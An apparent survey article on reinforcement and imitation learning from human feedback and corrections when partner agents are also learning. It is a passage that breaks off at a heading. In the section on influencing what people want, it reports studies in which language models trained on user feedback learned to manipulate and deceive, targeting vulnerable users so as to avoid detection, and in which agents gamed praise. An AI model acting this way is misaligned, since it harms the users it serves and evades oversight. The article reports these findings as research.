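This case doesn't prove that TAMER fails whenever feedback changes. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports that TAMER's inventors hold that it copes with shifting feedback because it keeps updating its predictions. Shah's team agree that this could work if the predictions keep up with the feedback. In their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback, but they note that it did well in other experiments.

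They also found that COACH ignores the discount factor $\gamma$, which makes distant rewards count for less. In their example, one route leads to a larger total reward and another gives more reward immediately. The better route changes at $\gamma=0.6$, but COACH always behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1. Their corrected version, E-COACH, provably converges for three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, whether the action matched the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage.

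*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to neural networks. In Minecraft, the agent learned from screen images to walk to a gold block or patrol a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback, although both trainers were again among the paper's authors. The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved.

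Deep COACH stores and reuses feedback to get more out of the little it receives. It weights each stored action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for changes in how often the agent would choose the action, but leaves the trainer's praise or blame unchanged. If that feedback was an advantage, it compared the action with a policy the agent no longer follows. During the patrol task, updates from stored feedback sometimes made the agent briefly forget what it had learned. The researchers attribute this to neural networks' known tendency to overwrite old skills during new training, but they did not test whether outdated praise contributed.

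*Pref-GUIDE* also stores feedback, but only as comparisons between moments a few seconds apart. The data came from 50 people who adjusted a continuous score while watching agents play three games, including one-on-one hide-and-seek. Nearly identical stretches of play often received very different scores at different times. The researchers assumed that a person's standard barely changes within five seconds, so they compared behaviour only within windows of that length and counted small score differences as ties.

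The researchers then trained reward models on these comparisons. With feedback from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, the resulting agents did better in all three games than agents trained on a model of the raw scores. Removing the windows made them worse. With feedback from all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than raw scores in one game, until the researchers had the 50 reward models vote on each comparison.

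A short window should help with learning partners too, since a partner's policy changes little in five seconds. But the policy may differ between windows from different weeks. Pooling those windows would then create the same contradictions as in the corridor example, unless the reward model takes the partner's behaviour as an input.

### Two learners and one evaluator

The advantage formula extends easily to two learners, although what follows is an inference from the formula and not an experimental result. In the corridor, robot 2 keeps left with probability $q$, and keeping left is worth $5q-3$ more to robot 1 than keeping right. If robot 1 keeps left with probability $p$, the advantage of keeping left is

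$$A(\text{left})=(1-p)(5q-3)$$

Suppose robot 1 goes left half the time. Going left has an advantage of +0.75 when $q=0.9$, but -1.0 when $q$ has fallen to 0.2. An evaluator who follows the formula praises the robot for going left and later blames it for the same action, although the robot has not changed.

In this two-action choice, robot 1's own learning changes $1-p$, which makes praise or blame stronger or weaker, but only a change in robot 2's policy can turn one into the other. With three or more actions, the agent's own improvement can do so too, as with the passable action above. An engineer who sees praise turn into blame should therefore find out whose policy changed. The agent can usually abandon an action it has outgrown for good, but an action that no longer suits the partner may become right again if the partner changes back.

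Advantage feedback can also be very weak when an agent most needs correction. If robot 1 keeps left 90% of the time and $q$ falls to 0.2, going left has an advantage of only -0.2, while going right, which it rarely does, has an advantage of +1.8. If robot 1 always keeps left, the advantage of left is zero for every value of $q$, even when the robot is losing 2 per meeting. The agent has to keep trying alternatives for this feedback to correct it. Real evaluators would probably complain sooner, because they would notice the robots blocking each other more often.

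Regret avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on how often robot 1 goes left, but it still depends on robot 2. Going left has a regret of 0 when $q=0.9$ and 2 when $q=0.2$. Asking people to judge against the best possible behaviour removes one source of change, but robot 1's best behaviour can still change when robot 2 learns.

The convergence proofs for COACH and E-COACH do not cover learning partners. Both assume a single environment with fixed rules for transitions and rewards, and an evaluator whose feedback consistently follows the chosen formula. With a learning partner, each piece of feedback can be correct for the partner's current policy and the updates can still fail to converge, as when both corridor robots follow good advice and keep swapping sides.

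### Inferring what a learning person wants

People often find out what they want by trying things, whereas the evaluators discussed so far already knew what a good result was. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026) studies how much an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning. In its example, a person samples several film genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. A recommender that treats the early choices as informed will misjudge that person's taste.

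In the simplest version, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward given by a fixed function $R^*$. A predictor sees the actions but not the rewards, and must estimate $R^*$. The estimate depends on how the learner learns, and the paper analyses two models of the learner.

A no-regret learner does nearly as well in the long run as if it had always taken the best single action. After $T$ steps, its total shortfall satisfies

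$$T\,R^*(a_{\text{best}})-\big[R^*(a_1)+R^*(a_2)+\dots+R^*(a_T)\big]\le f(T)$$

where $a_{\text{best}}$ is that best single action, $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the actions the learner took, and $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. If $f(T)=\sqrt T$, for instance, the shortfall is at most 10 after 100 steps and at most 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

A predictor can learn this person's best action by predicting that whatever the person did last is best. If rewards are between 0 and 1, someone who acted on these predictions would lose at most $1+f(T)$ in total. The 1 covers the first guess, when there is no earlier action to copy. If the environment has $|S|$ states, the predictor stores the last action in each one, and the bound becomes $|S|+f(T)$.

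The predictor cannot in general learn the full reward function. A diner who orders the same dish every night may love that dish and dislike the rest, or may like everything on the menu equally. Both explanations fit the orders, and the diner has no regret under either. Whatever the predictor guesses, it will be wrong by a fixed amount per night under at least one explanation, so its total error grows in proportion to $T$. The researchers point out that knowing only the best action may be of little use, for example if the reward has to guide behaviour in a different environment. A partner that learns creates something close to a different environment, because the agent may need the person's second choice once the first stops working.

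The paper's other model is a Boltzmann learner, who keeps choosing worse options sometimes, and chooses them less often the worse they seem:

$$\hat p_t(a)\propto e^{\beta \hat R_t(a)}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\big|\hat R_t(a)-R^*(a)\big|\le f(T)$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the learner's current belief about the rewards, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the learner favours the option that seems best. The condition on the right makes the beliefs approach the truth over time. Because such a learner also samples the less attractive options, the predictor can infer how much it values each option from how often it chooses it. The predictor takes the logarithms of these frequencies to recover the differences in reward, and a convention about the sum of the rewards fixes the overall level.

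If $f(T)$ grows like $\sqrt T$, the predictor's total error is, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, of the order of

$$\sqrt{T\log(|\mathcal A|\,T/\epsilon)}+\sqrt T$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The first term comes from inferring the learner's beliefs from a limited number of choices, and the second from the errors in those beliefs. Both grow more slowly than $T$, so the average error shrinks. The full bound also divides by the frequency of the rarest action, which makes it weak for options the learner seldom tries. A similar bound holds with several states.

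Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open two conjectures about how closely a predictor can match the choice probabilities of a fully informed Boltzmann learner. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They conjecture that the total mismatch can be kept to the order of $\beta\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,T}$ in problems without states, and to $\beta\sqrt T$ times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions in problems with states.

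All these results assume that the true reward and the environment's rules stay fixed. If a person steers robot 1 while robot 2 learns, the no-regret condition becomes much less informative. Suppose $q$ is 0.9 for the first half of the meetings and 0.2 for the second. Always keeping left then earns an average of 1.1, and always keeping right earns 1.35. Someone who always keeps right has no regret by this definition, although left earned six times as much as right in the first half. A predictor that copies this person would never learn that left was better in the first half.

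### Helping someone who is still learning

An assistant can also act on what it infers, and so affect what the person learns next. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a row of slot machines whose average payouts the person doesn't know. In each round the person asks for a machine, the robot plays that machine or another, and the person sees the payout. The robot sees the requests but not the payouts.

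If the person already knows the best machine and only occasionally asks for another by mistake, the robot can play the one requested most often. Its total expected loss stays finite however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail with a person who is learning. Someone who always asks for the machine with the best results so far may have bad luck with the best machine early on and stop asking for it. The robot then copies that choice, and the pair can stay on the worse machine forever. A better robot plays each machine occasionally, so that the person sees what each one pays, and otherwise follows the most frequent request.

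A person who learns well alone is not always the easiest to help. A person using a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift asks for the same machine again after a payout and switches at random after a loss. Alone, this strategy performs poorly in the long run because the person keeps leaving good machines after a single loss. But the robot can tell from each request whether the last round paid out, so it can work out the best machine as well as if it saw the payouts itself. In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, the person and robot together earned 3.5 less than they would have by always playing the best machine, close to the 3.2 shortfall of the best strategy playing alone. Across the simulated strategies, the more a person's early requests revealed about the best machine, the smaller the pair's shortfall (a correlation of -0.82).

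Misjudging the person greatly reduced the payout. One simulated person usually asked for the machine with the best record and sometimes for a random one. A robot that modelled this correctly raised the pair's total payout by 2.13, whereas a robot that assumed the person already knew the best machine lowered it by 3.95. For every type of learner except one, treating the person as an expert was worse than giving no help. Mistaking one type of learner for another could also do harm. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show which of these strategies is closest to how people behave.

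The payouts in this model depend only on the machine. If a second learner also affected them, a request to switch would still show that the last round went badly, but not whether the choice of machine or the other learner caused it.

### Evaluators who are also teammates

When an evaluator works alongside the agent, the evaluator's own behaviour also affects the result. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*. They describe it by how many strategies the person is willing to follow and how much of the person's behaviour the agent can observe during training.

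They first ran a study with 20 people in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. Participants had to plate and deliver a soup while a computer-controlled agent helped them. In one part they chose their own strategy as they went along, and in the other they followed a fixed plan. When free to choose, six people adapted to the agent by taking the bowl it had passed to them, and only two of the six finished the task. Ten people fetched a bowl themselves, and all ten finished. With the fixed plan, everyone finished, in an average of 46 seconds compared with 93 when they chose freely, and they reported less frustration and mental effort.

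These results suggest that adapting to an unfamiliar partner is hard, but they don't show that adapting caused the failures, because participants chose whether to adapt. The comparison with the fixed plan is also limited, because following instructions is easier than working out a strategy.

The researchers then tested three preference-learning algorithms with simulated humans on tasks that involved overtaking on a motorway or moving simulated robots in which the human controlled some joints and the agent controlled the rest. The algorithms did best when the human had one fixed strategy and the agent could observe it throughout training. Performance fell when the human switched among three strategies from one episode to the next, most of all in a task that neither the human nor the agent could do alone. The agent did much worse when it could not observe the human's actions and substituted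 random ones. If it lost access to the human's actions partway through training, performance dropped immediately.

Random actions are a crude substitute, and the researchers expect a learned model of the human to do better. Still, the experiments fit the corridor analysis. A preference label for joint behaviour depends on what both partners did, and here the person giving the label is one of them. If that person changes strategy, an agent can misread old labels even if it knows exactly who gave them and what they preferred.

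### When the agent influences what people want

In the dog experiment, people judged a dog by a standard that depended on its past behaviour. If a dog had behaved badly, people on average praised it for a step that earned other dogs punishment. An agent that tried to collect as much praise as possible could exploit this by performing badly at first and then improving. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents that treated human feedback as a reward to accumulate fell into loops that earned praise without producing the intended behaviour. This is one reason TAMER and COACH instead treat feedback as a comment on behaviour.

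In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the more general problem of systems that can change what people want. Their model adds a variable $\theta$ to the usual state $s$ to represent the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person judges events by a reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions affect both $s$ and $\theta$.

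In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates them at -100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then rates them at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him gives a higher total from the third step onwards. If it always uses his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob starts out as a believer, under the same rule the system tries to keep him a believer, even if he later changes his mind. Retraining on Bob's latest preferences may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

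The researchers compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's judgements should count, and find a fault in each.

| Which judgements count | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Those the person holds at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Those the person holds at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| Those the person held at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
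| Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Those held at each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Those held now, ignoring all future effects | Can still reward influence that works immediately, and limits what the system can do |
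| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All possible ones, each of which must rate the system at least as good as no system | May permit only inaction |

They consider TAMER closest to the first rule, because people give their scores live, and RLHF closest to the second, because people compare finished outputs. Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans far ahead has time to benefit from slowly persuading people, while one that plans only a short way ahead can favour clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but reduces trust later.

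Training can produce this kind of behaviour in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

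*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found milder evidence in a reward model used to train AI assistants. It tested whether the model favoured answers that could weaken users' control over their own decisions, such as by making a value judgement for them. The model sometimes preferred such answers to available alternatives, but showed no strong general preference for them. The paper suggests that people may like these answers in the short term, in which case labels that record immediate satisfaction would miss the later harm.

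*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. The limit applies to the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under a baseline policy, so the proposal depends on choosing a suitable baseline. That choice would be harder with several learning agents. Removing one agent from the comparison changes what the others learn, and therefore how they influence the person, so setting the baseline would require predicting how the whole group would have developed.

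## What a correction teaches when the partners are changing

A learner can copy the action a person took in a correction, or it can treat that action as evidence about the reward the person has in mind and work out how to earn more of that reward. The two methods often produce the same behaviour for one robot in a fixed environment, but they can lead to different behaviour when a partner is also learning.

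### Copying the corrected action

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions from recordings. The recordings contain only situations that the expert got into, so a learner that makes a small mistake soon faces situations with no example to copy. Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects the missing examples:

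1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

In a variant called HG-DAgger, a human supervisor decides when to take over, instead of answering whenever the algorithm asks. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, extend this approach with a system called CEILing. A robot arm first trains for two minutes on ten demonstrations. It then acts 20 times a second while a person watches with a gamepad, and the system gives each recorded step a weight $q$. A step that the person lets pass gets a weight of 1. If the robot goes wrong in a way that is hard to fix, the person presses a button and the following steps get 0. If the person steers the arm, those steps get a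 weight $\alpha$. Training continues in the background and minimises

$$L(s,a)=-q\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

which makes the policy more likely to repeat the actions with positive weights. The system sets $\alpha$ to the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones. With 900 uncorrected steps and 100 corrected ones, each correction counts nine times, so the corrections don't get lost among the ordinary steps. A hundred practice runs take about 20 minutes on a real robot.

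This method assumes that the person's action was right and that a step the person let pass was acceptable. Experiments with people cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Inferring the reward from a push

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and someone pushes the arm aside. A method that Bajcsy and others developed from 2017 onwards treats the push as information about what the person values. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe the method and extend it. The robot scores a whole movement $\xi$ by a weighted sum of features, such as its length and its distance from the laptop:

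$$R_w(\xi)=w\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

Here $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features and $w$ lists how much each one matters to the person. The robot knows the features but not the weights. When it feels a push, it bends its planned movement $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push to get a corrected movement $\xi_H$. It then updates its belief about the weights with Bayes' rule:

$$P(w\mid \xi_H,\xi_R)\;\propto\; P(w)\,P(\xi_H\mid\xi_R,w), \qquad P(\xi_H\mid\xi_R,w)\;\propto\; e^{\,R_w(\xi_H)-\kappa\lVert \xi_H-\xi_R\rVert^2}$$

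The right-hand formula assumes people tend to choose corrections that raise the reward, but dislike effort, which $\kappa$ measures. After a correction, the robot assigns more probability to weights under which the corrected movement scores well. It then plans the rest of its movement with the new weights, so a single push can change what it does in places where nobody touched it.

A push changes many features at once, however. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. Any of these could have been the person's reason. They propose replaying the robot's movement unchanged while the person moves objects in the scene, so that only the moved object can explain the edit. In one test, a cup stood beside a laptop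 and only the laptop mattered. None of their models learned this from movements of the robot, but one learned it from edits that moved the laptop. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so they have not shown how well other people would use the method.

### A handover whose timing changes

Handovers between robots depend on timing. In *EgoSwarm*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained teams of robots to pass garments to one another and analysed the failures of simpler systems. A robot that treats its job as done once it reaches the handover point may let go before its partner has a firm grip. In the opposite failure, each robot waits for the other to act.

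Suppose robot 1 holds out a parcel at time 0, robot 2 grips it after $g$ seconds, and robot 1 lets go after $t$ seconds. At first $g=2$, but robot 1 lets go at $t=1$ and the parcel falls. On the next attempt, a supervisor takes control of robot 1 and holds on until $t=2.5$.

If robot 1 copies this action, it learns to let go after 2.5 seconds. If robot 2 then learns a more careful grip that takes four seconds, the parcel falls again. If robot 2 instead learns to grip within one second, robot 1 holds on for a second longer than it needs to. Either way, the correction is out of date, like the preference labels in the corridor.

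A robot that infers a reward has to consider several explanations. Two of them are

$$R_{\text{clock}}=-(t-2.5)^2, \qquad R_{\text{grip}}=-(t-g-0.5)^2$$

The supervisor wants robot 1 to hold on for 2.5 seconds under the clock reward, and to let go half a second after robot 2 has a grip under the grip reward. While $g=2$, the two formulas are identical, so no number of corrections can distinguish them. When $g$ rises to 4 and the supervisor holds on until $t=4.5$, this correction scores -4 under the clock reward and 0 under the grip reward. Leaving out the effort term, a robot that began by treating the two rewards as equally likely now considers the grip reward $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as the clock reward, which makes it 98% sure of the grip reward. It can then adapt to any later value of $g$ without another correction, provided that it can see or predict when robot 2 will grip.

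So the same change in the partner that made the copied action useless also helped identify the reward. But this works only if the robot's list of features includes the relation between the two robots. If the features described only robot 1, the robot would have to conclude from the second correction that the supervisor had changed their mind or made a mistake. The method of Ngui's team suggests that, instead of waiting for a lucky change, one could replay robot 1's movement and let the supervisor adjust robot 2's timing until the handover looks right.

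Copying can work here too. If robot 1's policy takes the state of robot 2's gripper as an input, and the corrections cover a range of grip times, the policy can learn to let go after the grip. If the corrections come only from the period when $g=2$, they fit a rule based on the clock just as well as one based on the gripper, so the policy may learn either. Inferring the reward doesn't guarantee coordination, since two robots that both know the grip reward can still each wait for the other to start.

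### The order of corrections

A supervisor who can hold only one robot at a time may have to make the robots' performance worse before improving it. Li's team studied two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. Pushing one arm towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag until the person moves the other arm too. If the robots interpret the first push on its own, they infer that the person doesn't mind squashing the groceries.

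Li and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence of $K$ corrections together:

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda^{K-i}R_w(\xi_H^i)-\kappa\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert a_H^i\rVert^2$$

Here $\xi_H^i$ is the planned movement after correction $i$, $a_H^i$ is the force of that correction, and $\lambda$ controls how much the earlier movements count. For each candidate set of weights, the robots compare this score with the best score any sequence of $K$ corrections could have achieved. A first push that looks bad under the true weights is then weaker evidence against them, because no available sequence could have avoided the squeeze.

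Nine people each corrected the arms in five episodes, and the robots had to pick the intended reward from three candidates. The robots were right 82% of the time using the sequence, 53% using only the final movement, and 31% treating each push separately, which is no better than guessing. In a simpler simulation with 15 people, the final movement was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot, but much less informative when there were two.

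This result comes from two robot arms that follow one plan and share one estimate of the reward, so they are not separate learners. If the second arm had its own policy and reacted to the first push, the person's next correction would partly be a response to that reaction, which the formula leaves out.

### When people step in

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested how a robot's behaviour affects people's decisions to correct it. Sixty participants each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push it at any time. The robot's own plan would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. Its motion was either legible (exaggerating its direction so that people could quickly tell where it was going), predictable (taking a short and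 efficient path) or illegible (heading towards the wrong places first), with ten participants in each of the six combinations of success rate and motion style. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning, but it followed a script.

The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it late. Instead, people held it to a higher standard.

| | Robot that planned to succeed in 25% of trials | Robot that planned to succeed in 75% of trials |
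|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Part of the path left at the first correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Part of the path left at the first correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |

The style of motion had no significant effect on how often people missed a failure or corrected a success. People who used more force tended to correct more precisely, as the effort term in the reward-inference method assumes, but the link was weak. For the less competent robot, it was weaker when the motion was legible than when it was predictable. The analysis of when people stepped in treated all of a person's trials as independent, which probably makes the differences in timing look more certain than they are.

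Combined with the planned success rates, these figures imply that about 26% of the uncorrected trials with the less competent robot were heading for failure, against about 1% with the competent one. The paper instead reports 4.1% for the less competent robot and 7.1% for the competent one, which is inconsistent with its own figures for missed corrections. Silence was therefore probably least reliable with the robot that most needed correcting, which matters for any method that treats silence as approval.

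The moment when someone steps in can also be informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 3,585 corrections by 120 people on the same task. They trained one model to predict when a person would intervene if the robot ought to be heading for goal $h$, and another to predict the goal from where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it. They then combined the two:

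$$P(h\mid \text{time},\text{grab})\;\propto\;P(\text{time}\mid h,\xi_R)^{0.8}\;P(\text{grab}\mid h)^{0.2}$$

The combination identified the goal better than either model alone for corrections made during the first 90% of the robot's path. When the researchers included later corrections, timing made the estimate worse, because people often grabbed the arm close to the goal, where its position was already enough to identify the goal. Timing also didn't help once the robot knew where the person had let go.

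The robot in these experiments never learned. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot during training on three tasks and tended to intervene when its progress stalled. Depending on the participant or task, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a robot that copied every correction would often have replaced a better action with a worse one. The researchers recommend using corrections as soft guidance.

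All of these results come from single robots, apart from the work with the grocery bag. The finding that people miss failures and make poor corrections should carry over to teams, since a team gives the supervisor more to watch. Applying the more specific findings to teams requires care. Robot 2 can stall progress while the supervisor corrects robot 1, so a model of timing has to include both robots' movements. A change in robot 2 could also alter the standard people apply to robot 1, though none of these studies tested this. If robot 2 starts to ruin handovers, the supervisor may see the pair as incompetent and let more of robot 1's mistakes pass, much as people's praise for the virtual dog depended on its past behaviour.

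### Imitating a team whose members may deviate

DAgger asks the expert about situations that the learner's own mistakes create. In a team, other agents can create new situations too. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study this with a mediator that recommends an action to each agent, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The mediator has a policy $\sigma$ and learns it from recordings of an expert mediator with policy $\sigma_E$. Write $J_i(\sigma)$ for agent $i$'s expected return if everyone obeys, and $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$ for its return if it alone changes its recommended actions by some rule $\phi_i$. There are then two ways to compare the learner with the expert:

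$$\text{value gap}=\max_i\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

$$\text{regret gap}=\mathcal R(\sigma)-\mathcal R(\sigma_E), \qquad \mathcal R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

The value gap measures how much worse off an obedient agent is under the learner than under the expert. The regret $\mathcal R$ is the most that any agent could gain by disobeying. If the regret is zero, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, which resembles a Nash equilibrium but lets a mediator coordinate the agents' choices.

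A small value gap doesn't guarantee a small regret gap. Tang's team construct a game of $H$ steps in which the learner visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert does, yet the regret gap grows in proportion to $H$. The two policies differ only in a state that the expert never visits, but an agent can reach that state by disobeying. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) adapts the proof to games with no fixed end.

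*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states and two opponents. Player 2 chooses between a state where nobody scores and a guessing game that favours player 1 if player 1 plays it well. When experts play, player 2 never enters the guessing game because it would lose. Recordings of expert play therefore contain no example of how to play the guessing game, so player 2 can enter it and exploit a player 1 that has learned from these recordings.

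How well a learner can do depends on what it may ask. Let $\epsilon$ be the imitation error that a method reaches on its own training objective, and let $u$ limit how much any single action can change an agent's return if the expert's recommendations apply afterwards. A small $u$ means that the expert can recover from one bad move. Leaving out constants, Tang and colleagues prove these bounds:

| Method | What it needs | Bound on the regret gap |
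|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning of the whole team | The expert spends at least a fraction $\beta$ of its time in every state | $\epsilon uH/\beta$ |
| MALICE | The same coverage | $\epsilon uH$ |
| BLADES | An expert who answers questions | $\epsilon uH$ |

MALICE reuses the recordings but gives more weight to the states that a deviation would make common. BLADES extends DAgger by letting each agent deviate in every allowed way, asking the expert what to recommend in the resulting situations, and retraining on the answers. For $\epsilon=0.001$, $u=1$, $H=100$ and $\beta=0.01$, the bound is 10 for cloning and 0.1 for both MALICE and BLADES.

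Trying every deviation is rarely practical. An agent with two actions and 20 states has more than a million ways to disobey. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, avoid this in games between two opponents. They measure success by the Nash gap, which is zero only at an equilibrium:

$$\text{Nash gap}(\mu,\nu)=J(\mu^*,\nu)-J(\mu,\nu^*)$$

Here $J$ is player 1's expected return, which player 2 tries to minimise, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two policies, and each star marks a best response to the other player's policy. The researchers prove that learning from fixed recordings can leave a large gap even with unlimited data and complete knowledge of how actions change the state. Their algorithm MURMAIL instead trains an opponent to seek out states where the learner differs most from the expert, and queries the expert for actions there. The number of answers required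 to reduce the gap to $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-8}$. With a second algorithm, MAIL-BRO, it grows only like $\varepsilon^{-4}$, but MAIL-BRO relies on a program that can compute best responses.

The later algorithm, MAIL-WARM, reduces this to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, and Freihaut and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that exponent. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many answers, compared with 256 times as many for MURMAIL. MAIL-WARM keeps one player on the expert's policy and trains the other to reach each state in turn, even if going there is a bad move. It then records what the expert does in those states and clones that behavior. In a small grid game with 72 states, the Nash gap of ordinary cloning stayed roughly constant as the data grew, while MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both reduced it.

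These tests used computed policies as the expert, and a person could not answer nearly as many questions. The bound for MAIL-WARM also grows with the cube of the number of states. For the grid game, that cube is about 373,000, before any other factors are included. This is a worst case, but it suggests that questions for a human supervisor would have to be limited to the most useful ones.

For a team of learning robots, the theory gives a reason to collect corrections after a partner has changed. A partner that learns will depart from the recorded behaviour even if it is not trying to exploit anyone, and recordings of a settled team may not show how to respond. But the expert in these papers has a fixed policy. Suppose an expert team always keeps left in the corridor, and robot 2 has since learned to keep right. The expert still tells robot 1 to keep left, and the robots block each other.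 The expert's policy still has zero regret, because it is an equilibrium for both robots to keep left. A supervisor who watched robot 2 would give better advice. The guarantees also cover only one agent deviating at a time, whereas several learning partners can change together.

### Corrections for robot teams

Mattson (2026), summarising thesis research in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that researchers have not fully extended learning from demonstrations, corrections and preferences to teams, where cooperation, decentralised control and non-stationary dynamics require new methods. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) also describes the theory as underexplored, and says that most experiments make strong assumptions or cover only cooperation.

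*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a project with 96 robots, includes a version of HG-DAgger in which human operators take over individual robots and all the corrections train one shared policy. The system copies only stretches in which a human chose every action, which leaves out the hesitation and jerky movement around each takeover. Pooling the corrections gives the policy more training data, but it doesn't address how one robot should respond when a partner with a different policy changes.

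*EgoSwarm* addresses coordination but uses no live corrections. Liu and colleagues recorded about 50 hours of people working together while wearing cameras and motion sensors on their heads. They used these recordings, along with robot data, to train robots that act on their own observations and short messages from their neighbours. Across three tasks with 30 trials each, the robots succeeded 72.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% when trained with half of the human recordings and 22.2% with none. The recordings include waiting, interrupted handovers and recovery from failures, which demonstrations by one person cannot show. But training ends before the robots start work, so no robot works with a partner that is still learning.

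None of these experiments combines live human corrections with several robots that learn separately. The two-arm study by Li's team comes closest, but its arms share one plan. In a handover experiment, people could correct robot 1 while robot 2 either learns or keeps a frozen policy. Comparing the two conditions would show how much of the change in people's corrections comes from robot 2's learning, and whether an inferred reward stays useful longer than a copied action.

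## Which behaviour the feedback must cover

Preference labels that cover only good teamwork don't show whether that teamwork is a Nash equilibrium, because evaluators never see what happens when one agent departs from it. Recordings of experts have the same weakness.

Suppose two agents each choose L or R, and the engineer doesn't know which of two games they are playing.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Payoffs in game A | Payoffs in game B | Do evaluators see it? |
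|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| R, R | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| R, L | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| L, R | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | No |

In game A, agent 1 earns 1 more by choosing R whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 then does best by choosing R too, so the only equilibrium is (R,R). In game B, the same reasoning leads to (L,L). But evaluators who compare (L,L) with (R,R) find them equally good in both games, so they choose each with equal probability, and collecting more of these labels doesn't help distinguish the games.

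An engineer who settles on (L,L) is right in game B but wrong in game A, where agent 1 can double its payoff by switching to R, leaving agent 2 with nothing. Randomising can reduce the gain from switching but can't remove it in both games. If agent 1 chooses R with probability $x$, it could gain $1-x$ by switching to R in game A and $x$ by switching to L in game B, so in one of the games it can gain at least 0.5.

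A few labels of a different kind, comparing (R,L) with (L,L), would be enough to tell game A from game B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator judging for agent 1 prefers (R,L) 73% of the time in game A and 27% of the time in game B. If both games seem equally likely at first, then once one answer leads the other by three labels, the game it favours is 95% likely. Reaching that lead takes about six labels on average.

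### Three degrees of coverage

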